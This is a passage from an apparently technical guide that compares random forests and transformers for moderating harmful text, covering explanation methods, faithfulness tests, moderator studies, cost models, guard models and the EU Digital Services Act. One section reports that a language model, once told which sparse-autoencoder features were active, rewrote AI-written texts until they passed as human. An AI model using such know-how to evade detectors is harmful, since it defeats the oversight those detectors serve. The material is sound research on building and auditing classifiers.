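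In practice, the software moves from the baseline to the text in small steps, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies by the distance. It then adds up the 768 entries for each token to get that token's contribution. The slope at the text itself would be a poor substitute, because the sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A word that produced a very high score could therefore seem to have no influence. The contributions add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's, apart from a small error due to the steps. But they depend on the choice of baseline, and the embeddings along the way don't correspond to any real words.

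Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), who present the explanation library *INTERPRETO*, estimate that one explanation takes 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient calculations. If a platform with a million posts a day explained 1% of its decisions with 100 runs each, the explanations would take a million runs a day, as many as classifying the posts.

### The dispute over attention

The network computes attention weights anyway, so they seem to offer an explanation of its predictions without extra computation. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) points to an unsettled debate over whether they do explain them, and cites two papers from 2019, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*.

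Attention weights can be a misleading measure of a token's influence. Each update is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so a large weight on a token whose value is close to zero contributes almost nothing. Different weights can also produce the same update, as weights of 0.6 and 0.2 would if they were swapped between "Norlanders" and "rats" and the two tokens had identical values. By the last layer, the list at "rats" already contains information from the other words, so a weight on it does not measure the influence of that word alone.

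However, attention weights are part of the model's computation, and they may have affected the score even if other weights could have produced the same one. The sensible compromise is probably to treat a large attention weight on a word as a reason to test that word, for example by deleting it and seeing whether the score changes.

Training can also change attention a lot. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) measured the overlap between a model's attention and the words people had highlighted. The overlap had an F1 of 0.019 after ordinary training, and as high as 0.572 when the model was trained to attend to the highlighted words. This makes the attention look much more reasonable, but it doesn't establish that those words determine the model's score for a text.

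### Two tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with two tests, which *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes. If $r$ is the set of words that an explanation highlights,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the score falls without the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce it. For "Norlanders are rats", three possible highlights do as follows:

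| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Norlanders, rats | 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| rats | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62 |
| Norlanders, are | 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

"Rats" alone does almost as well as both nouns on comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency reveals that the score also depends on a target.

Highlighting more words generally improves both results, so a fair comparison has every method highlight the same number of words. Deleting words also produces texts unlike the training data, as *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) points out, so the score may fall only because the text is unusual. That paper therefore adds "soft" versions of the tests, which randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding according to the token's importance. Another useful check is to delete the same number of random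 words and see how far the score falls.

Arshad and Shahzad (2024), in *Understanding hate speech*, ran both tests on transformers that classify Urdu posts. (They describe high sufficiency as good, the reverse of the usual reading, so it is worth checking the direction in any paper.) The table shows two of their three models, along with the overlap between each method's highlights and those of human annotators:

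| Model | Method | Overlap with human highlights (F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | Shapley values | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| | LIME | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| BERT-Hinglish | Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| | LIME | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.003 |

For XLM-RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients came closest to the human highlights, but Shapley values were the most faithful. BERT-Hinglish is a starker case. Its Shapley highlights matched people's better than XLM-RoBERTa's did, yet deleting them hardly changed its scores. The model's earlier training was on Hindi in Latin letters, so it may have classified posts in Urdu script by cues that none of the methods picked up. Anyone looking only at the highlights would have thought it was reasoning sensibly. (LIME's low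 overlap is partly due to a limit on how many words it could select.)

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found little agreement between methods. They compared how four methods ranked the words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The highest correlation between any two methods was about 0.45, and LIME's correlations with the others were near zero or negative. On HateXplain, deleting the top-ranked words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.72 with Integrated Gradients, 0.64 with attention and 0.25 with LIME. However, they trained a separate model for each method, and LIME could select fewer words, so the drops are not a fair comparison of the methods.

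### Two explanations of the same classifier

In March 2026, Dhara and Sheth applied Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on the Civil Comments dataset. Shapley values mostly concentrated on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread the credit over many more tokens.

The false positives were typically political or emotional comments that didn't harass anyone, such as a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". For these comments, the Shapley values pointed to isolated triggers, such as a swear word or political jargon. The false negatives contained toxicity that was indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, and no word in them had much weight.

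The more diffuse explanations are hard to use. For one comment that the model correctly classified as harmless, with a probability of 0.997, the three tokens with the largest Integrated Gradients values were "away", "war" and "to". A moderator could do little with this list, although it may be a fair account of how the network computed the score.

Dhara and Sheth describe a trade-off between covering the context and being clear. They may be right, but they chose their examples by hand and ran no faithfulness tests, so we can't tell from their study which explanation was more accurate. Both could be accurate, because one method measures the effect of removing words and the other measures the effect of gradually changing embeddings. When a word seems to have triggered a false positive, a builder can check by replacing it with a neutral one. If the score hardly changes, either the explanation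 was wrong or another word has the same effect.

### Why people's preferences don't settle it

ToxCCIn is an early attempt to build explanations into a transformer. Xiang and colleagues assumed that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic part. BERT gives every token a toxicity score, and the highest becomes the post's score. They trained it both on labels for whole posts and on toxic passages that people had marked.

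They then took 637 toxic or offensive posts and showed annotators the three highest-scoring words from this model and from logistic regression, without revealing which was which. The two annotators agreed 78% of the time, and on those posts their preferences were:

| Preferred explanation | Civil Comments | OLID (another dataset of posts) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based model | 59.4% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
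| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| No preference | 14.2% | 39.6% | 22.3% |

The BERT-based model was also the better classifier, with a macro-F1 of 0.891 against 0.826 for logistic regression. But unlike logistic regression, it was trained to mark the words that people mark, so the preference is hardly surprising.

Annotators liking an explanation isn't evidence that it is faithful to the model. Logistic regression adds up word weights, so the words it highlights did raise the score. Annotators sometimes disliked these highlights because they included harmless words, such as the name of a group. If the model flags posts partly because they name a group, an explanation that hides this will look better but be less useful to an auditor.

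One of ToxCCIn's errors shows that highlighting the top-scoring word can miss what determines the model's decision. The model flagged a comment whose writer said they had never seen a suspect identified as a "brown" man, and "brown" had the highest score, 0.527. When the researchers replaced "suspect" with "mom", the score for "brown" fell to 0.141. With "scammer", it rose to 0.972. "Brown" scored highest every time, but a different word determined whether the model flagged the comment. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that the highest token score equals the post's score, but each token's score depends on the whole sentence.

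### Do explanations help moderators?

The best evidence on how explanations affect moderators' speed comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled passages. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

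The policy rule made no difference to speed. The labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which comes to about 37 hours of work per 100,000 posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either. Of the 25 moderators, 84% preferred the labelled passages, though only 36% became significantly faster and 12% became slower. (The slower ones had all seen that version first, so they may just have needed time to get used to the posts.)

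People had written these explanations, and the researchers deliberately made 10% of them wrong and added another 10% of posts that broke no rule. The best model then available for producing such labels had an F1 of 53%, so the savings might have been smaller with model-generated explanations. The labels are also more like a forest's named features, or a checklist, than LIME's numbers.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested actual LIME highlights from RoBERTa on 283 crowdworkers. Each saw 12 tweets that the classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate, half of them wrongly. Highlights reduced the rise in negative feelings from 3.4 to 1.7 points on a scale from 6 to 30, but the study reports no significant gain in accuracy over having no explanation. It also reports better accuracy with highlights than with explanations showing a small edit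 that would make the tweet acceptable. However, the published averages, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close to fit the reported size of that effect, so it is best to ignore this comparison.

A wrong suggestion with a good reason attached can do harm. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had ordinary users report illegal posts under German law. One group of 150 got a single AI suggestion with a rationale, and another 150 got arguments for and against several legal categories:

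| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Users correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Users correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

If these percentages hold, the single suggestion leads to more correct reports only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Professional moderators know the rules better and work much faster, so they may be harder to mislead. But the appeals that platforms send to human reviewers probably contain a high share of the classifier's mistakes, and persuasive explanations are most dangerous when the classifier is wrong. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that language models' written explanations for misclassified texts sometimes included irrelevant or excessive detail to justify the wrong decision.

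### Getting readable features out of a transformer

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) extract readable features from inside a transformer and train a simple classifier on them. They use it to detect AI-written text, but the method could also apply to harmful text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $h$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it. Training minimises

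$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises nonzero entries, which encourages each entry of $h$ to respond to one recognisable thing. The rest of the process has four steps:

1. Run each document through Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, and apply sparse autoencoders at four of its layers. For each feature, keep the highest value anywhere in the document.
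2. Have another language model describe each feature in at most 20 words, after seeing texts with high, low and zero values.
3. Have that model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature responds to 50 other texts. Discard the feature if the correlation with the true values is below 0.7.
4. Train logistic regression on the remaining features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

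The table compares the results with a fine-tuned Gemma and with logistic regression on more than 930 conventional style features. The last column is recall at a 5% false-positive rate on the first new test set:

| Detector | AUC, same source | AUC, new test set | AUC, second new test set | Recall, new test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional style features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 33.6% |
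| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 | 53.2% |
| Readable features from fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 | 49.1% |
| Readable features from original Gemma | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 | 89.2% |

On familiar data the readable features cost little accuracy, and on new data those from the original Gemma did much better than the fine-tuned model. (For that version, the researchers adapted the autoencoders to the training texts. With the autoencoders unchanged, recall was 61.3%.)

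The descriptions held up reasonably well. In one test, a language model rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time. The effect on the score correlated with the feature's estimated importance at about 0.8 for academic peer reviews, but only 0.41 to 0.62 for more varied texts. In another test, a language model that knew which features had been active rewrote AI-written documents in up to three rounds, and 60% to 100% of them then passed as human. A plain request to make the text sound human worked at most 8.7% of the time. The features therefore clearly affect the detector's decisions, but publishing them also helps people evade it.

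The main weakness is that some descriptions are too broad. In an informal check, about half were almost exactly right, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. For example, if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the description will be just "Tom" and will still pass the correlation test.

Some of the best features were very simple, such as the word "thorough", or double colons after a bold heading. The colons appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by humans. Ordinary software could count such things without running Gemma, so sparse autoencoders might also be a way to find new features for a random forest. Nobody seems to have tried this on harmful text, and features for implicit hate are unlikely to be that simple.

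### Looking for bias

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether word-level explanations reveal bias in hate-speech classifiers. They replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Then they checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave the identity words more weight in the texts where the score changed most.

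Deleting words and measuring the size of the slopes both worked well. For one language model, scores changed by an average of 5.02 points out of 100 in the half of the texts with the largest slopes on racial terms, compared with 0.09 in the other half. Asking the same model whether its decisions were biased didn't work. It flagged only 86 of 4,000 decisions, and the scores for those 86 changed less than average.

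Explanations were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the words in a few hundred validation texts worked better and often took less computation. Training models to rely less on identity words reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. After that training, attention weights were a much worse guide to the remaining bias, but deleting words still revealed it.

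Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. Adding copies of the training texts with the groups swapped cut BERT's average score change for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments it missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. An auditor therefore also has to measure error rates for each group, whatever the explanations suggest.

### The two models side by side

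This comparison assumes that the forest uses features with readable names:

| | Random forest | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | exact Shapley values for the features, and the score after any feature changes | approximate numbers for the words, and the score after any word changes |
| The whole model | a ranking of all the features, but too many trees to follow | no list of features, unless someone extracts them with a sparse autoencoder |
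| Bias audit | error rates by group, word swaps, and retraining without a suspect feature | error rates by group, word swaps, and training to rely less on identity words |
| Correcting an error | add, change or remove a feature, then retrain | add labelled examples, then retrain |

The toy features can't distinguish the complaint about a teacher's abuse of Norlanders from the abuse itself, so a forest trained on them would give both posts the same Shapley values. That explanation would describe the forest correctly but wouldn't help the person complaining. It would at least make it obvious why the forest treats the two posts alike, since none of the features captures whether the writer endorses the abuse.

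With a transformer, a moderator could delete "My teacher said" and "so I complained" and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use the context. The test is easy to run and understand, but it doesn't show why the model didn't use the context or which other posts have the same problem. The builder needs a set of similar examples to find that out.

To fix the mistake in the forest, the builder needs a feature for endorsement, which is hard to write by hand, as the trouble with "said" showed. For the transformer, the builder can collect a few hundred labelled posts that quote abuse and train on them, without defining endorsement. This is often easier, but the training changes all the parameters slightly, so decisions on unrelated posts can change too. Retraining the forest can also change other decisions, but the builder can see which feature is new.

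The forest loses most of its advantage in explainability if its features aren't readable. With 30,000 n-grams, its explanation is a list of words and numbers, much like LIME's, though the numbers are exact. With embeddings, the features aren't words, so to find which words mattered, the builder would have to delete words and rescore the text, as with a transformer. If the features are a language model's answers to a checklist, a moderator can see that the answer to "Does it threaten a group?" was yes, but explaining that answer requires a post-hoc method for the language model.

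## Choosing one classifier or running both in sequence

If a platform pays for computing per text, a transformer that catches even slightly more harmful text than a random forest is usually worth its extra cost. The forest makes more sense when there are few posts and the transformer would need a dedicated machine. Running a forest before RoBERTa saves very little money, but running a cheap classifier before a large language model can save a lot.

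Whoever makes the choice should first write down:

- the cost of a missed harmful post and the cost of a wrongful flag
- the number of posts per day, and the share that are harmful (from labelling a random sample)
- the hardware already running, and how long a post can wait
- how often the policy changes
- who must receive reasons for a decision

### The expected cost

Suppose $N$ posts arrive per day, a share $\pi$ of them harmful, and a classifier has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Its expected daily cost is

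$$E = N\left[\pi(1-r)C_m + (1-\pi)fC_f + c\right] + F$$

where $C_m$ is the cost of a missed harmful post, $C_f$ the cost of a wrongful flag, and $c$ the computing for one post. $F$ covers whatever doesn't depend on volume, such as labelling or a server that sits idle most of the day.

$C_f$ is at least a moderator's time, and more if the software removes posts without review. Nobody can put a sensible price on a missed death threat, but a builder can ask how many wrongful flags they would accept to catch one more. That ratio also determines the threshold. If a post's score $p$ is an accurate probability, not flagging it costs $pC_m$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)C_f$, so the software should flag when

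$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_m + C_f}$$

With $C_m$ = $1 and $C_f$ = $0.50, the threshold is 0.33. Scores are often inaccurate as probabilities, especially after class weighting, so picking the threshold that minimises $E$ on validation data is safer.

### A small forum and a large platform

Take a forum with 2,000 posts a day and a platform with a million. In both, 1% of posts are harmful and the two error costs are $1 and $0.50. At a 1% false-positive rate, the forest catches 70% of the harm and RoBERTa 75%. (These recalls are invented, but a gap of 5 points is plausible given the hate-speech comparisons.)

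By the earlier estimates, the platform pays about $7 per million short posts for RoBERTa and $0.53 for a forest on word features, because it keeps its servers busy. The forum runs the forest on its existing web server at no extra cost, but for RoBERTa it rents the small server from the same estimates around the clock, at $4.58 a day.

| Per day | Forum, forest | Forum, RoBERTa | Platform, forest | Platform, RoBERTa |
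|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful posts | 6 | 5 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Wrongful flags | 19.8 | 19.8 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Cost of errors | $15.90 | $14.90 | $7,950 | $7,450 |
| Computing | $0 | $4.58 | $0.53 | $7 |
| Total | $15.90 | $19.48 | $7,951 | $7,457 |

On the platform, RoBERTa costs $6.47 more to run and prevents $500 of harm from missed posts. On the forum, it catches one more harmful post a day for $4.58, so the random forest is the better choice unless a missed post costs more than $4.58.

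With equal false-positive rates and no fixed costs, the extra recall that pays for extra computing $\Delta c$ is

$$\Delta r = \frac{\Delta c}{\pi C_m}$$

To pay for itself on the platform, RoBERTa needs a recall gain of 0.00000647/(0.01 × 1), or less than a tenth of a percentage point. $N$ cancels out, so a large volume alone doesn't favour the forest. The forest is the better choice when harmful posts are rare and missing one costs very little. If 0.1% of posts were harmful and missing one cost a cent, RoBERTa would need 65 more percentage points of recall to pay for itself.

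The forum's result depends almost entirely on the cost of the rented server. If posts can wait, the forum could rent it for about five minutes a day, which costs one or two cents. The forum may not need the server at all. *AI-Model for Probabilistic Assessment and Classification of Harmful Digital Content* (Kumar, Kalpana and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT classified 134 comments a second on a standard processor. At that speed, 2,000 posts would take 15 seconds, and RoBERTa would become the better choice for the forum too.

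Relabelling training posts after policy changes can cost the forum more than computing. Relabelling 2,000 posts at 10 cents each costs $200 for either model. If the policy changes every month, that is $2,400 a year, compared with $1,670 for the server. A prompted model needs only a sample of labelled posts to check its decisions.

### Guard models and prompted models in 2026

A guard model is a model that its developer has already trained to detect harmful prompts or answers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 ready-made systems, including guard models and general language models with a moderation prompt. These three did best on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless chatbot prompts, with no significant difference in how much harm they caught:

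| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Price per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters (guard model) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129, or $4 in batches |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $29 |

In batches on a fast GPU, a guard model with 8 billion parameters costs about as much per text as RoBERTa did on a slow rented processor. (RoBERTa would also be cheaper on that GPU.)

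The accuracy figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts. With only 300 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1% even if the measured rate is 0.0%. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 0.51 for an NVIDIA guard model and 0.26 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 on the chatbot conversations in ToxicChat.

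Smaller guard models can come close to larger ones. On the Aegis 2.0 prompts, the compact models in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) had an F1 of 0.802, against 0.815 for the larger WildGuard, and one of them took 0.019 seconds per request instead of 0.744. They were weaker at judging chatbots' answers and at languages other than English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists an average F1 on answers of 0.836 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard, and 0.809 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

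A platform with its own rules also needs a model that can apply them. According to *TRACE* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard can do this and explain their verdicts, while Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard do neither.

Paschalides and colleagues directly compare prompted models with DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned transformer, on hate speech detection. The table shows macro-F1 on three datasets. The prompted models received each dataset's definition of hate speech, and DistilBERT trained on each dataset's labels. Jev is a hosted model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text.

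| Model | Texts written to fool classifiers | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Median latency | Price per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | not measured | not measured |
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 336 ms | $33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 844 ms | $120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1,426 ms | $1,177 |

DistilBERT agreed most closely with the labels on the two datasets of ordinary posts. Part of its lead may come from learning the annotators' habits, but a platform that trusts its own annotators wants a classifier that learns how they label.

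By the break-even formula, the platform should pay for Jev instead of RoBERTa if Jev catches at least 0.3 percentage points more of the harmful text at the same false-positive rate. The threshold is 1.1 points for Luna and 11.7 points for Sol. On the forum, Luna would cost 24 cents a day and need no training labels, so it is a serious alternative to the random forest.

But the forum would have to check how often the model flags harmless posts. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used a Claude Haiku model to judge 1.25 million comments from news sites. The model caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and flagged 18.8% of the others, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by those labels. At that rate, the forum would have 372 wrongful flags a day, costing $186. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the model would also catch somewhat fewer toxic posts.

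### Clearing the easy texts first

In a two-stage system, a cheap model scores every post and clears the ones with very low scores, and a better model judges the rest. If the models cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per text and the first passes on a share $p$, the average cost is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + p \cdot c_2$$

As *CT0* (2026) points out for a similar system, running both models in sequence costs less than using the second alone whenever $p < 1 - c_1/c_2$. Here $p$ is the fraction of posts the first model passes on, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per post of the first and second models. A forest in front of RoBERTa therefore lowers the cost if it passes on less than 92% of posts.

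The second model can't catch harmful posts that the forest doesn't pass on. Suppose the forest passes on 97% of harmful posts and the second model catches 90% of those. The overall recall is 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%. Of the platform's 10,000 harmful posts a day, the forest misses 300 and the second model misses another 970.

If the second model alone would have caught 90%, and its misses have nothing to do with the forest's, the forest costs the platform 270 catches a day. When the forest passes on 20% of all posts, the daily savings are:

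| Second model | Alone | After the forest | Saving | Saving per lost catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | $7 | $1.93 | $5.07 | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $120 | $24.53 | $95 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1,177 | $236 | $941 | $3.49 |

If a missed post costs $1, the forest is worth adding only in front of Sol. The real loss may be smaller, because the second model would probably also have missed many of the harmful posts that the forest clears. The table also leaves out the wrongful flags that a first stage prevents. At $0.50 each, preventing 540 of them would offset 270 additional missed posts. The tester can settle this by running both models on the same labelled posts and calculating $E$ for the whole system.

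RoBERTa may be a better first stage for Sol than the forest. It would cost only $6.47 more per day and would probably miss less harmful text. *Escalate or Close* (2026) supports this with a test on web requests, some of which were attempts to break into a server. Each first stage passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to a second model, Jev. For a type of attack missing from the training data, Jev alone caught 99%, compared with 79% when ModernBERT was the first stage and 19% when an n-gram model was.

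A first stage isn't worth adding if it ranks texts badly. *WebOverlay* (2026), which detects pop-ups covering web pages, tested a first detector that needs less compute than its main one. Sending 75% of pages on to the main detector kept 86% of the pop-ups, and sending 47% kept 69%. The paper recommends running the main detector on every page except when traffic peaks.

### Measured two-stage systems

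*Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a two-stage design for a video platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures one for a chatbot. In the chatbot system, a lightweight probe reads the network's activations while the chatbot writes, and calls a classifier that needs more computing only when the probe's score warrants it. The chatbot produces the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computing and $c_1$ is close to zero. On the developers' dataset, the combination resisted attacks better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computing. The two stages complemented each other because their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

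The system closest to a forest followed by a transformer was slower than the transformer alone. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) put boosted trees with TF-IDF features in front of a transformer with 322 million parameters to screen Chinese chatbot prompts. The trees classified a prompt as harmful or harmless when their confidence was high, and sent the rest to the transformer. In a live test on 130 prompts, they sent only seven to the transformer, and the system classified 129 correctly. But it took an average of 41.6 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 21.8 for the transformer alone.

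The first stage took 38.9 milliseconds per prompt, mostly because it compared each prompt with the training texts. Passing a prompt on and running the transformer took another 50.6 milliseconds. Since 5.4% of prompts were passed on, the formula gives an average of 38.9 + 0.054 × 50.6 = 41.6 milliseconds. The system still cut the work on the transformer's expensive chip by 95%, which could matter if that chip is the bottleneck.

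Chen also reports a much shorter time of 14.3 milliseconds, from a simulation that used precomputed features and passed 34% of prompts to the second stage. That figure omits the first stage's time on those prompts. Including it gives 10.5 + 0.337 × 21.8, or 17.8 milliseconds, which still excludes the time needed to compute features and transfer prompts between stages.

The ratio of first-stage to second-stage cost, $c_1/c_2$, explains much of the difference in results between systems. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one system sent 30% of its decisions to the larger model and matched that model's accuracy at 37% of its cost. Another sent 56% to the hosted model and cost 8% more than using the hosted model alone, with no gain in accuracy. By the formula, the first stage cost about 7% as much as the second stage in the first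 system and about half as much in the other.

Passing uncertain texts to a second model also helps only if that model classifies them more accurately than the first. Paschalides and colleagues classified texts with Laya, a model built on ModernBERT, then passed the 20% it was least certain about to a GPT model. When that model was Sol, macro-F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.730 to 0.763, but with the cheaper Luna it fell to 0.714. They didn't time the combined system.

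The share of posts passed to the second model can drift after launch. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that this drift can make a system start losing money without anyone noticing, and recommends monitoring the share. Monitoring the share won't reveal harmful posts that the first model wrongly cleared. To find some of them, the platform can send a random 1% of cleared posts to the second model. With 800,000 cleared posts a day, this sample costs about $9 with Sol and would include about 90 of the wrongly cleared harmful posts each month.

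### What EU law requires platforms to tell users

The Digital Services Act's main rule on reasons is Article 17. Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, a hosting provider that removes, hides or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
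- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means in making the decision, including whether software detected the post
- the law or contract term that the post allegedly breaks, and why
- how to challenge the decision

There are exceptions, such as for deceptive bulk advertising and for users whose contact details the provider doesn't have.

For the Norlander post, a statement might read: "We have permanently removed your post in all countries. Our software detected it and made the decision. The post compares people of one nationality to rats and calls for driving them out, which rule 4 of our terms prohibits. You can file a complaint through the link below, go to a certified dispute body, or go to court." Only the third sentence depends on what the classifier found, and the platform's other software can fill in the rest.

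A score alone, from either model, can't supply that sentence. A forest with named features comes closest because its builder can link "animal comparison" and "call to expel" to particular rules. But the toy forest would give the same, wrong reasons to the person who complained about the teacher. A transformer with a separate output for each rule could at least identify the rule, and highlighted words can point to the passage. Someone would still have to explain why the passage breaks the rule, either case by case or in a template.

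Identifying which rule a post breaks is also harder than flagging the post. Paschalides and colleagues tested models on sorting texts into six classes, including threats, dehumanisation and no hate. DistilBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.474 after training on the task, and the best of six ready-made models had 0.538. The researchers advise against treating a model's answers to separate questions as verified reasons for a sanction.

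Article 17 doesn't mention feature weights or Shapley values. On a plain reading, it requires an explanation of why the post breaks a rule, not of how the classifier calculated its score. A platform could therefore comply with either model if a moderator or a well-tested template completes the output, and an opaque model isn't ruled out. Other articles add duties that are also the same for both models:

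| Duty | Article | Are micro and small firms exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe algorithmic decision-making and human review in the terms | 14 | no |
| Report the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation every year | 15 | yes |
| Tell people who report illegal content if software handled the report | 16 | no |
| Give a statement of reasons | 17 | no |
| Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | 20 | yes |

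A forum run by a small company therefore has to give reasons even though it doesn't have to publish error rates.

In a two-stage system, the explanation for a decision has to come from the stage that made it. If a random forest sends a post to RoBERTa, and RoBERTa's classification leads to the post's removal, the forest's named features explain only why the post was sent to RoBERTa.
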